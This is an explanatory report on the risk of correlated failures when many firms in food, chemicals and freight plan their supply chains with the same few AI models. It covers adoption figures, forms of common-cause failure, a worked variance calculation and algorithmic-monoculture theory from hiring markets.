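# Correlated failures when many firms plan their supply chains with the same AI models

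## How AI models enter supply-chain planning, and the argument for concern

Supply-chain planning means deciding how much of a product to make, stock and order, who to buy it from, and how to move it. Food companies, chemical producers and freight firms have long used software for this. Some now also use foundation models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which are large AI models trained on broad data and used by many firms for many tasks. Few companies build such models, so many firms may plan with the same ones. A flaw in one model could then lead all the firms using it to make mistakes in the same week, which might disrupt a supply chain that could easily absorb a mistake by one firm.

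Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that share parts. Failures are correlated when several firms fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. There is little direct evidence from live supply chains, and much of the case for concern rests on theory, laboratory tests, simulations and older shocks that did not involve AI.

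### One order, from shop to factory

A supermarket that sells tinned tomatoes needs a demand forecast, an estimate of how many cases it will sell next week. It uses the forecast to make a replenishment decision: when to order from the regional warehouse, and how much. The warehouse adds up its shops' orders and chooses a supplier, say one of three canneries, and then a carrier, the haulage firm that will fetch the goods. The cannery adds the order to its production schedule, which sets what each line makes each day, and orders tomatoes and tinplate.

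Forecasts can be wrong and deliveries late, so each of these firms holds safety stock, which is inventory beyond what it expects to sell. A common textbook rule sets safety stock at z × σ × √L, where σ is the typical size of the weekly forecast error (its standard deviation), L is the number of weeks a delivery takes, and z reflects how rarely a shop is willing to run out. If σ is 20 cases, delivery takes four weeks and the shop accepts running out in one order cycle in twenty (z = 1.65), it holds 66 spare cases. Because the rule relies on the shop's own past errors, it doesn't account for errors of a new kind. A better forecast lowers σ, which reduces the safety stock the shop needs under the rule. Supply Chain Dive reported that Walmart's supply-chain staff count this reduction among the benefits of AI forecasting.

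Orders tend to swing more the further they travel from the shop. Suppose that the shop, the warehouse and the cannery each aim to hold two weeks' worth of stock, and that each takes the latest week's demand as its forecast. When demand rises, each firm orders enough to replace what it has just sent out, plus two weeks' worth of the increase. Sales then go up by a tenth and stay there:

| Week | Shop sells | Shop orders | Warehouse orders | Cannery makes |
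|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |

Real planners smooth their forecasts, so real swings are milder, but the pattern is common enough to have a name, the bullwhip effect. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) traces it to forecast errors, order batching, price changes, and firms not knowing what the others know. Caution makes it worse. In the paper's simulated four-stage chain of AI agents, the agents instructed to avoid running out of stock produced the most volatile orders upstream. This matters for shared models because no firm in the table made a mistake. Each applied a sensible rule to the number it received, and a small misreading of sales at the shop would have travelled up the chain just as the real rise did.

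### Adviser, interface, agent

A foundation model can read emails, supplier notices and transcripts of phone calls, which older planning software could not, so it becomes part of planning even where it makes none of the plans. At C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker (a firm that finds lorries for companies with goods to move), one AI tool gathered 318,000 tracking updates in a month from one type of phone call. A second tool fed them into the system that predicts arrival times, as Johnson (2025) reported in the *Journal of Commerce*. If the first tool recorded a call incorrectly, the predicted arrival time would be wrong too.

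Firms use these models in three ways. As an adviser, the model answers questions and a person decides. Walmart (2025) described a tool that lets staff ask which items arrived short at certain stores and get recommended next steps. By mid-2026, its supply-chain staff were also consulting AI about bottlenecks across the network, according to CFO Dive (2026). An employee may recognize a bad answer and reject it, but may also accept it when in a hurry.

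The model can also serve as an interface to a conventional forecasting or optimisation program. For example, a planner might type that a plant will close next week and ask what to reorder. The model turns the request into inputs, the program computes the quantities, and the model puts the result into words. The model can still spoil the plan by passing on a wrong input or misreporting the output. *AI agents for supply chain*, a product page from the vendor Blue Yonder, describes a similar arrangement. Its tools work through the customer's ordinary warehouse, transport, order and planning systems, though they make some of the decisions themselves.

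An AI agent is a foundation model set up to take actions, such as placing an order, as well as give advice. C.H. Robinson (2026) said that it now uses hundreds of connected agents for pricing, orders, freight matching and securing capacity, and that customers get a price in 32 seconds. One agent monitors available trucks and matches a carrier to each shipment, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that detecting a disruption and acting on it once took days and can now take minutes. This speed makes agents attractive, but it also removes most of the time in which someone might have noticed a mistake.

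Automation alone is not evidence that a company uses a foundation model. Walmart's "self-healing inventory" automatically redirects stock between sites, which ordinary optimisation software can also do. Companies call both foundation models and optimisation software AI, and seldom say in their announcements which they mean.

### Which layer the firms share

Two firms that use "the same AI" may share the model itself, the cloud (the rented data centres on which everything runs), the planning software, or a data feed such as a weather or freight-rate service. Some products combine several of these. Blue Yonder's chief executive said in 2025 that its new applications run on the company's own platform, Snowflake's data cloud and Microsoft's Azure, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Blueprint for the AI supply chain* (2025). In May 2026 Blue Yonder said it would also build planning and warehouse agents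 on Nemotron, a family of open models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. A grocer and a paint maker that both buy these products would share software, cloud services and models, even if they had never dealt with each other.

The risk depends on which layer of technology the firms share. When a cloud service goes down, all its customers stop planning at the same moment and know it. A flawed model keeps producing plausible numbers, so its users may not notice the problem. Planning software can push its users in one direction even without a foundation model, for instance through a default rule on how far to raise safety stock after a late delivery. A faulty data feed can mislead different models in the same way, and choosing a different model from its rivals does not protect a firm from this.

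Firms may not know which AI components they share with other firms. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) maps AI products as networks in which each component depends on others further up. A product's maker generally knows the components it uses directly, may know those one step further up, and rarely sees the whole network. When a developer updates an upstream model, products built on it can break or behave unexpectedly, and downstream firms may be unable to reverse the change without switching supplier.

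### Who uses AI for planning in 2026

Official surveys suggest that most firms in these sectors do not use AI for anything. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of American businesses and about 14% of retailers were using AI in some business function in early May 2026. Smith's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (2026) compiles slightly earlier figures from the same survey, which were 12% for manufacturing, 8% for transportation and 5% for agriculture. Adoption looks slightly higher in Europe. In 2024, 17.3% of EU manufacturers and 11.2% of transport and storage firms used AI, according to Eurostat figures cited in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026), and the share across all sectors has since risen from 13.5% to 20%.

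Even these numbers overstate AI use in supply-chain planning, because they include firms that use AI only for other work, such as drafting marketing emails. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American firms on which functions they use AI for. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of adopters, while distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common. Two thirds of adopters used AI only to assist with tasks. Only about one in ten businesses answered the survey, but with some 117,000 responses it is still by far the broadest evidence available.

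Distribution Strategy Group's *Distributors Reach an AI Inflection Point* (2026), a trade survey of 233 executives at wholesale distributors, covers planning more directly. Of those executives, 27% said their companies were using AI at scale. Among companies implementing AI, 28% used it to forecast demand and 22% to manage inventory. The group drew its respondents from its own mailing list and warns that they are more enthusiastic about technology than the typical distributor, so the shares among all distributors are probably lower.

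Counting firms can also understate AI use, because a few very large companies move much of the food and freight. Adoption rises with size, and 37% of American firms with 250 or more employees use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the overall share at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. The big food retailers are among the users. Walmart says that agentic systems help it anticipate demand and decide where to hold inventory. Fortune (2025) reported that Albertsons, a grocer with more than 2,200 stores, uses AI for forecasting and for planning the labour that restocks its shelves. According to *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores* (Stroh, 2026), the discount chain is handing ordering schedules, lead times and supplier coordination to software from RELEX.

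In freight, C.H. Robinson has 75,000 customers, so its AI agents can affect many firms. WiseTech, whose freight software is the most widely used among global forwarders, is also building agents, but more for customs, tracking and accounting than for planning. Johnson found that most logistics professionals had not yet noticed a change in how they work. There is very little public evidence on the chemicals industry. *Agentic AI Cuts Supply Chain Costs at Microsoft and Dow* (Blake, 2026) describes the only named case, Dow, which uses agents to handle freight invoices, a bookkeeping task rather than a planning one.

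No public list appears to exist of which model sits behind which planning system. Walmart names ChatGPT and Gemini as partners for its shopping services but names no model for its supply chain. In C.H. Robinson's 2026 statement, an executive stresses that the company builds and owns its AI, also without naming a model. Yet on a customer page published by Microsoft, the same executive credits OpenAI models, rented through Azure, for the company's generative AI tools. A company can evidently call its AI in-house when it has built its own software on top of another company's model. Blue Yonder likewise calls its Nemotron-based agents "owned intelligence, not rented intelligence". The fullest disclosure comes from Shipsy, a smaller logistics-software firm. According to its *Models* documentation, customers can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and switch between them in the settings.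 Gemini 2.5 Flash is the default for Shipsy's agent templates, so customers who never change that setting will all be running the same model.

### The argument in five premises

Some people inside the industry share the worry. Metzger, who heads industry AI at the software company SAP, and Gieger warn that firms using similar data and optimisation logic could all concentrate their demand on the same suppliers and transport.

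1. Many firms' plans depend on a few models.
2. Those models err in the same direction at the same time.
3. The errors reach actual orders.
4. Stocks, spare capacity and substitutes cannot absorb them.
5. Firms acting alone will not fix this.

If all five premises hold, shared models create a systemic risk, meaning a risk that a whole sector stops delivering, and there is a case for outside rules. The argument depends on each premise for a different reason. Without premise 2, sharing an AI supplier is no worse than sharing a spreadsheet supplier. Without premise 4, some planners have a bad quarter but shelves stay stocked. Premise 5 determines who would have to act and doesn't affect the size of the danger.

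Premise 1 is true in 2026 in a weak sense. Several of the largest food retailers and the largest American freight broker use AI in planning, and the few model disclosures all point to four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA. But the argument needs something close to a stronger claim, that the same few models determine the quantities in a large share of all orders. The surveys give some evidence against this. Firms use AI least in planning, and some of what they do use there is probably forecasting software without a foundation model. The only figure on concentration is that 63% of distributors that have adopted AI use ChatGPT, which is weak evidence about orders because employees may use it only for correspondence.

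Current trends make premise 1 more likely to come true. Gieger and Metzger cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on supply-chain software with agentic features will grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030. Such forecasts tend to be too high, but a fraction of that growth would still matter, and it need not involve many firms. If four or five planning-software vendors settled on the same default model, premise 1 could become true on the strong reading within a product cycle, without any decision by a grocer or chemical company. An outsider could not see this happening, because no company publishes what share of order volume each model determines.

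## What counts as a correlated failure, and how much correlation matters

Suppose two grocers each run out of tinned tomatoes in one week out of fifty. If their failures were independent, both would run out in the same week one time in 2,500, or about once in 48 years. If they instead run out together every two years, their failures are correlated. This definition covers only how often failures coincide. Premise 2 also specifies a cause, the shared model, but firms can fail together for several other reasons.

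### Five ways for firms to fail together

| Form | Example | What links the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model unavailable | The model's servers fail on a Monday morning and no grocer using it can place orders | One online service |
| Same wrong answer | After an update, the model ignores public holidays and tells every grocer to order too little | One flaw in one model |
| Same wrong input | A weather service forecasts a heatwave that never comes, and several different models all cut orders for tinned tomatoes | One source of data |
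| Convergent choice | Every grocer's model picks the cheapest reliable cannery, which cannot fill all the orders | One supplier with limited capacity |
| Cascade | One cannery's model orders too little tinplate, the cannery stops, and the grocers it supplies run out | Trade between the firms |

An outage, a shared wrong answer and a shared wrong input are all common-cause failures. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a vocabulary for car engineers, uses this term when two or more parts fail directly because of a single event or root cause. In a cascade, one part fails and brings down another. A cascade can start a common-cause failure. For example, when the cannery in the table stops, all the grocers that depend on it run out for the same reason. A cascade can also feed back into the part that failed first. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry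 and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a power cut that causes an internet outage, which then causes more power cuts.

A cascade takes time, so a grocer that hears of trouble at its cannery may find another cannery before its shelves are empty, but a common-cause failure gives no such warning. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve, model a large population of AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their model, a cascade stays small if each failed agent brings down fewer than one other on average. A shock that hits every agent directly has no such threshold, and adding more agents does not dilute its effect.

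Common causes also weaken backups. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, makes this point about redundant equipment, but it also applies to suppliers. A grocer that keeps a second cannery in reserve expects the two to fail together very rarely. If both canneries plan with the same model, the reserve may fail in the same week the grocer needs it. Common causes weaken cross-checks too. ISO describes a system that compares two temperature sensors and shuts down if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift by the same amount, the system detects nothing. Similarly, a grocer that checks its own forecast against its supplier's can miss an error that both forecasts share because they come from one model.

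Convergent choice differs from the other forms because it can happen even when no firm's plan contains a mistake. The cheapest reliable cannery is the best choice for each grocer, as long as most of the others go elsewhere. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated fifty AI agents hiring freight carriers. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to a single carrier that could serve only a fraction of them. The agents started with the same preferences, so they agreed before any of them had acted.

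Convergent choice can therefore do harm even if premise 2 is false. Evidence that models rarely make the same mistakes would not count against this, and more accurate models might make the harm worse, since models that are all good at finding the best supplier will tend to find the same one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove the related result that a group can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even when the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, but they allow in a footnote that hiring could become congested if firms all pursue the same candidates.

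Failures may be correlated even when firms don't have similar preferences. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that run entirely different models but partly follow what the others do, and follow more closely under stress. The agents' behaviour still rises and falls together. Grocers' agents, for example, would raise their own orders when they saw rivals stocking up, most of all when stock was short. The analysis uses illustrative parameters, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it would.

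The usual definitions of systemic risk from finance do not cover all of these forms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes one definition that requires successive losses along a chain of institutions. That definition covers a cascade but not fifty grocers misled on the same morning. The paper adds separate categories for a single widely used model that fails and for several models that fail together, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data.

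### Frosts, opposite errors and human planners

Suppose an unforeseeable late frost kills much of the tomato crop. Every grocer's plan turns out wrong in the same week and in the same direction, so these failures meet the definition of correlated failures. Sharing a model did not cause them, because fifty planners using different methods would also have missed the frost. But sharing a model could still affect how the grocers respond. If fifty AI agents turn to the same foreign cannery within minutes, they overload it, whereas human buyers phoning around for several days might have spread their orders more widely.

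Errors in opposite directions are harder to classify. Suppose a faulty update makes the model overstate sales in cities and understate them in rural areas. A city grocer orders 100 pallets too many and a rural grocer orders 100 too few. Both orders are wrong because of the same update, but a cannery that supplies both grocers receives a normal total order and can fill it. The rural grocer's customers still find empty shelves. Error correlation, written ρ (rho), is negative when errors tend to cancel, so by that measure this case is harmless or even helpful. ρ is the right measure of the load on a shared supplier but a poor measure of how many shops run out.

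Large groups of firms cannot rely on their errors cancelling in this way. Two firms' errors can be exact opposites, but a third firm's errors cannot be the opposite of both. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that if every pair among N sources has the same correlation, that correlation cannot be lower than −1/(N−1). For fifty grocers, the limit is about −0.02.

Human planners were never fully independent. Many learned the same safety-stock rule, use the same few planning programs and read the same weather and market forecasts. The shop, warehouse and cannery whose orders swung so widely all followed one rule without any AI. Hedden and Raghavan describe algorithms as replacing "idiosyncratic human judgment", which may be fair for hiring managers reading CVs but seems less fair for a grocer's replenishment desk, where software has suggested order quantities for decades.

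So the relevant quantity is added correlation, which is ρ under AI planning minus ρ under the planning that AI replaces. It could be large if AI takes over judgments that buyers used to make in their own ways, such as how seriously to take a supplier's warning. It could be close to zero if the AI is only an interface to a program that the firms already shared. It could even be negative if firms replace a common default rule with models fitted to their own sales. Firms can also share a component and still make different decisions. In tests on fairness benchmarks, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and Kumar, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while the effect of sharing a foundation model depended on how each user had adapted it.

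The human baseline may also differ between forms of failure. Ezaki and colleagues cite experiments in which people's choices diverged when the payoffs rewarded being different, while AI models kept making similar choices. Human planners would then be a better protection against convergent choice than against a bad weather forecast that everyone reads. No measurement of ρ for human supply-chain planners appears to have been published, so they can't yet be compared with AI planners on this measure.

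### How errors add up

Let each of N firms place an order that differs from what it needs by a random error. The errors average zero over time and have a standard deviation of σ, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances, each σ², plus a covariance of ρσ² for every ordered pair of different firms. There are N(N−1) such pairs, so

variance of total orders = Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ² = Nσ²(1 + (N−1)ρ).

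With ρ = 0, the variance of the total is Nσ². The typical error in the total then grows with √N while the total itself grows with N, so a supplier with many independent customers can manage with a small proportion of spare capacity. With ρ = 1, the variance is N²σ², and the typical error grows as fast as the total.

Dividing the total by N gives the average error per firm, whose variance is σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/N). As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so the standard deviation of the average error never falls below σ√ρ.

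To see where this floor comes from, it helps to write each firm's error as the sum of a shared part and a private part, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does for AI models:

error = σ(√ρ × U + √(1−ρ) × ξ).

U is the same random number for every firm, ξ (xi) is a separate one for each firm, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging many firms' errors cancels the firm-specific parts and leaves σ√ρ × U. Because of the square root, even a small ρ leaves a noticeable shared error. Its standard deviation is 22% of a single firm's at ρ = 0.05 and 55% at ρ = 0.3.

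The same result can also be put as a number of firms. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller set of independent ones. With independent errors, the average over N_eff firms has variance σ²/N_eff. Setting this equal to the variance above gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

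N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, the errors of a thousand grocers average out no better than those of three or four independent grocers would.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences relate, and found that they were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. Ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8, so people also shared mistakes, but fewer than the models did. The human figure is probably too high, because Kohli drew the answers at random from a pool, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The figures may also not carry over to forecasting tomato sales, which is a very different task from judging sentences.

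### Fifty grocers and 2,500 spare pallets

Fifty grocers each need an average of 1,000 pallets a week. The errors in each grocer's orders follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 100 pallets. Suppliers expect to ship 50,000 pallets in total and can find another 2,500, a margin of 5%. How often will total orders exceed 52,500 pallets?

When ρ = 0.05, the variance of the total is 50 × 100² × (1 + 49 × 0.05) = 1,725,000, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1,313 pallets. The margin of 2,500 pallets is 1.90 standard deviations, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than that about 3% of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows.

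| ρ | Standard deviation of total | Margin in standard deviations | Chance of passing the margin | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 707 | 3.54 | 0.02% | 50 |
| 0.05 | 1,313 | 1.90 | 3% | 14.5 |
| 0.3 | 2,802 | 0.89 | 19% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 31% | 1 |

If their forecasting errors are independent, the grocers overwhelm their suppliers about once a century. At a correlation of ρ = 0.05 it happens once or twice a year, and at ρ = 0.3 nearly every five weeks, even though no grocer has become worse at forecasting. The frequency rises by the largest factor at low correlations, so a correlation that looks negligible between two firms can matter a great deal across fifty.

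How alarming this is depends on how correlated human planners were before AI. If AI raised ρ from 0 to 0.3, the chance would rise from 0.02% to 19%. If human planners were already at 0.2, it would rise from 14% to 19%, and suppliers would already have built a bigger margin.

The table holds σ fixed, but AI may also reduce it. If ρ rises from 0.05 to 0.3, each grocer's typical error must fall from 100 pallets to 47 to keep the total as steady as before. If ρ rises from 0.2 instead, a fall to 83 is enough. An improvement of that size is plausible for a firm with poor forecasts. But firms that forecast better usually cut their safety stock, and if suppliers also trim their spare capacity, the better forecasts lower costs without making the system safer.

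The risk falls quickly when only some firms share a model. The variance formula still holds if ρ is the average over all pairs of firms. Suppose twenty of the fifty grocers share a model, with ρ = 0.3 among themselves and zero for every other pair. Only 190 of the 1,225 pairs share the model, so the average ρ is 0.047 and the chance of passing the margin is 2.5%. This assumes the grocers are equal in size. If the twenty were the national chains, the chance would be much higher.

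The normal distribution is the weakest assumption, because it suits many small errors but fits badly when a model works well for years and then fails for everyone. Suppose the grocers' errors are independent except in one week out of 200, when a faulty update makes each grocer order an extra 100 pallets. Measured over many years, ρ would be about 0.005, and the normal formula would put the weekly chance of passing the margin below 0.1%. The true chance is about 0.5%, because orders run about 5,000 pallets over in the faulty week. Nagaraj and Lee use a better measure for such cases, the average loss in the worst weeks. Under their formula, the grocers would over-order by about 50 pallets each in the worst 1% of weeks, even if there were thousands of them, compared with an average of half a pallet over all weeks.

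The example also treats the 2,500 spare pallets as available to anyone who needs them, though they may be in the wrong region or hold the wrong product. It assumes that each week's errors are independent of earlier weeks, but a flawed model may repeat its error until stocks run out. It also leaves out under-ordering, which empties shelves and idles factories, and responses that might help, such as a buyer questioning a strange order or a supplier rationing stock.

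In this example, ρ describes how the sizes of errors move together. Tests such as Kohli's record only whether each answer was right or wrong, which gives a different correlation. Suppose two grocers' errors have ρ = 0.3, and each grocer runs out only in the one week out of fifty when its error is worst. They will run out together about four times as often as they would if their errors were independent, yet the correlation between their failures is only about 0.06. A correlation measured on right and wrong answers therefore can't be used directly as ρ in the formula for orders.

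## The theory of algorithmic monoculture, and whether it applies to supply chains

Most of the theory of algorithmic monoculture is about hiring and college admissions. Its best-known result, by Kleinberg and Raghavan, is that sharing a more accurate algorithm can leave a group worse off, even without an outage, a faulty update or any other accident. If the same were true of planning models, sharing them would cause firms small losses every week, on top of any losses in a crisis.

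### Two firms and one ranking

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither can see it. Each firm chooses between two imperfect rankings. One comes from its own recruiter, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the other firm's recruiter. The other comes from an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

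The firm that hires first should use the more accurate list. The choice is harder for the firm that hires second. Once the algorithm's top candidate has been hired, the second firm can take the algorithm's next choice or have its own recruiter independently assess everyone who remains, including anyone the algorithm underrated.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, both firms can adopt the shared algorithm even though it leaves them worse off. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that the firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because that rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Then, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt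 whatever the other does, although both would do better on average if neither used it.

The conditions hold in only some standard models of ranking. In one common model, Plackett–Luce, it makes no difference whether a firm shares its rival's ranking or uses an equally accurate one of its own. In a simulation with fifteen candidates and a different kind of error, sharing a ranking was better.

### Three canneries

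Suppose the firms are two grocers and the candidates are three canneries, each with room for one more customer this season. Cannery A would save a grocer £100,000 compared with importing, B would save £50,000, and C would save nothing. The grocers do not know which is which. Each grocer can rely on its own buyer or on a shared AI model.

The Mallows model gives each ranking a probability proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ (phi) measures accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both conditions always hold for this model. If φ is 2 for the buyers, each extra pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. The six possible rankings then have weights of 1, ½, ½, ¼, ¼ and ⅛, which add up to 2.625, so a buyer gets the whole order right 1/2.625 = 38% of the time. If φ is 2.15 for the shared model, it gets the whole order right 41% of the time.

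If both grocers use the model, the cannery it ranks last gets no order. If they use their own buyers, the result depends on both rankings. Adding up all the combinations gives the chance that each cannery is the one without an order:

| Cannery without an order | Both use own buyers | Both use shared model |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| B | 28.6% | 27.7% |
| C (worst) | 59.9% | 59.5% |

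The best cannery, A, goes unused more often when both grocers use the shared model, even though the model ranks canneries more accurately than their buyers do. Both grocers miss A if the model ranks it last, whereas if they rely on their own buyers and one ranks A last, the other may still choose it.

The next table shows what a grocer saves on average, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

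| | Rival uses own buyer | Rival uses shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Grocer uses own buyer | £62,100 | £61,500 |
| Grocer uses shared model | £63,600 | £61,700 |

Each grocer saves more with the shared model, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and save £61,700 each, but they would have saved £62,100 each if both had used their own buyers.

The loss is under 1% and appears only when the model's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a grocer whose rival used the model would do better with its own buyer. Above it, the model is so much more accurate than the buyers that both grocers gain from sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, with three candidates, firms lose about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. But Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that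 the damage can be much greater when a bad choice is worse than no choice, which could be true of a cannery that takes an order and fails to deliver.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) puts a bound on how bad this can get. It covers any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. It shows that if no candidate has a negative value, firms that each choose their own source of advice together get at least half the total value possible under the best choice of sources.

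This guarantee assumes that every ranking is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If the right order can be half as likely as the wrong one for some pairs, the guaranteed share falls from a half to a fifth. If the bias has no limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The guarantee therefore weakens or disappears under Premise 2, which is about models that err in a consistent direction, such as one that keeps ranking an unreliable cannery above a sound one because its data are out of date.

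### Many firms, many opinions

A second opinion adds little when there are only two grocers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies markets with many firms, a fixed number of jobs and more applicants than jobs. All the firms want the same people, but applicants differ in which firm they like best. If the firms share an algorithm, a single estimate determines whether an applicant gets any offer, whereas if they judge independently, an applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly enough.

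When firms score applicants independently, an applicant's highest score becomes a reliable measure of their true value as the number of firms grows, and almost all the jobs go to the best applicants. Adding firms doesn't change the errors if they all use the same algorithm. With enough firms, independent judgements therefore select better applicants, even if each is much less accurate than the shared algorithm. Applicants may still like the shared algorithm, because anyone who gets one offer gets offers from every firm and can choose their favourite.

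The result depends on very large errors being rare. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that when such errors are common enough, independent judgements do no better than picking applicants at random, because the jobs go to whoever some firm has greatly overrated. If buyers sometimes overrate suppliers that badly, fifty grocers might do better with one decent shared model than with fifty independent buyers. Neither paper has data on what kind of mistakes buyers make.

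A larger problem for supply chains is that both papers cover only markets that have settled, with every job filled and nobody able to improve on their match. Settling takes time, and a grocer whose first-choice cannery turns it down may have empty shelves for the two weeks it takes to find another.

### Limited capacity

*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models a market in which all the firms choose whom to interview at the same moment, so they cannot adjust to each other's choices. Each firm can interview a limited number of people, and a shared algorithm scores each applicant by their chance of passing an interview. An applicant with several offers accepts one at random, and the other firms have wasted an interview. For grocers, an interview would be a request for stock, and the score would be the chance that a cannery can supply it.

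In one of the paper's examples, two firms can each interview a fifth of the applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Anyone who passes one firm's interview would also pass the other's. If both firms interview the top fifth, together they hire 18% of all applicants. If they divide the top two fifths between them, they hire 32%. The gain from interviewing different applicants is larger with more firms and fewer interviews each, and for fifty firms it can approach a factor of fifty.

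Firms can spread out across applicants without a central planner. Baek and colleagues find that if each firm responds to what the others are doing, the best possible plan would beat the result by less than 15% in every case they tested. But a firm can respond only if it knows how many rivals are after the same applicants, and it can't easily learn this from its own records. To distinguish a group in which 10% of interviews lead to a hire from one in which 15% do, with 90% confidence, a firm would need 162 interviews in each group, and its rivals would have to keep their behaviour unchanged throughout. A grocer that chooses canneries once a season could never collect that much evidence. Baek and colleagues conclude that hiring platforms should tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant.

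Supply chains already have one such signal, which the model leaves out. An overloaded carrier can raise its price or quote a later date, and the next customer can go elsewhere. This should help most where AI agents get live quotes, and less where contracts fix prices for a year. But in an extension of the model, firms keep interviewing until they reach a hiring target. If they all chase the top applicants, fifty firms need up to fifty times as many interviews as they would if they spread out. Similarly, grocers that fear running short might send duplicate orders to several canneries, which would then see demand that doesn't exist.

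All of this assumes that firms sharing an algorithm get the same answer. But a shared planning model takes in each firm's location, sales and contracts, so a grocer in Leeds and one in Lyon might get different lists of canneries. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025) show in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* that when capacity is limited, a public ranking adds nothing to total welfare because it changes only who gets the best items, whereas personal recommendations increase welfare by sending people to the items that suit them best. Fifty grocers with the same model are therefore at most risk of congestion when their needs are also alike, which may be true of national chains buying tinned tomatoes.

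### The case for the defence

Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom co-wrote the 2021 paper, reject most objections to monoculture in hiring. The most common objection is that an applicant rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected everywhere. They reply that firms still have the same number of jobs to fill. Once the first firm has hired the top-ranked applicant, the next firm hires the second, so sharing an algorithm may change who is jobless but not how many people are.

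They also reject two objections about agency: that a single algorithm leaves applicants less able to improve their chances, and that it is easier to game. They find that a single algorithm can make either problem better or worse. Separate algorithms, for example, reward people who can afford to send out more applications, and an applicant can still game one firm's algorithm.

They take two other objections more seriously. One is lost information, the effect that Peng and Garg describe. The other is too little exploration: if everyone always picks the option with the best record so far, a good option that starts with bad luck may never be tried again. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people choosing between two options in this way. Society more often failed to identify the better option when everyone shared one record than when separate groups each kept their own.

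Hedden and Raghavan's main reply to both objections is that one shared algorithm can combine many others. They simulated 1,000 candidates and compared three systems: one ordinary shared algorithm, independent algorithms at each firm, and a shared "ensemble" that averaged the independent scores. The ensemble chose the best candidates, closely followed by the independent algorithms, and the ordinary shared algorithm came last. In a longer simulation, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, the ensemble also hired the people with the highest total value. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building such an ensemble may not be practical, since someone would have to collect all the separate judgements. They also doubt that independent methods work as well as the theory suggests, because real recruiters and algorithms share many of their mistakes.

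### From jobs to orders

The reply about exclusion does not apply to order quantities, because the number of pallets that grocers order in a week isn't fixed. If a shared forecast is 10% too low, they all order 10% too little, and no other buyer takes the rest. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing a model can exclude more people when there is no such limit, and give the example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. For tinned tomatoes, the harm may only be a delay, because grocers will order more once their shelves run low, but a grower with a ripe crop can't wait for those orders.

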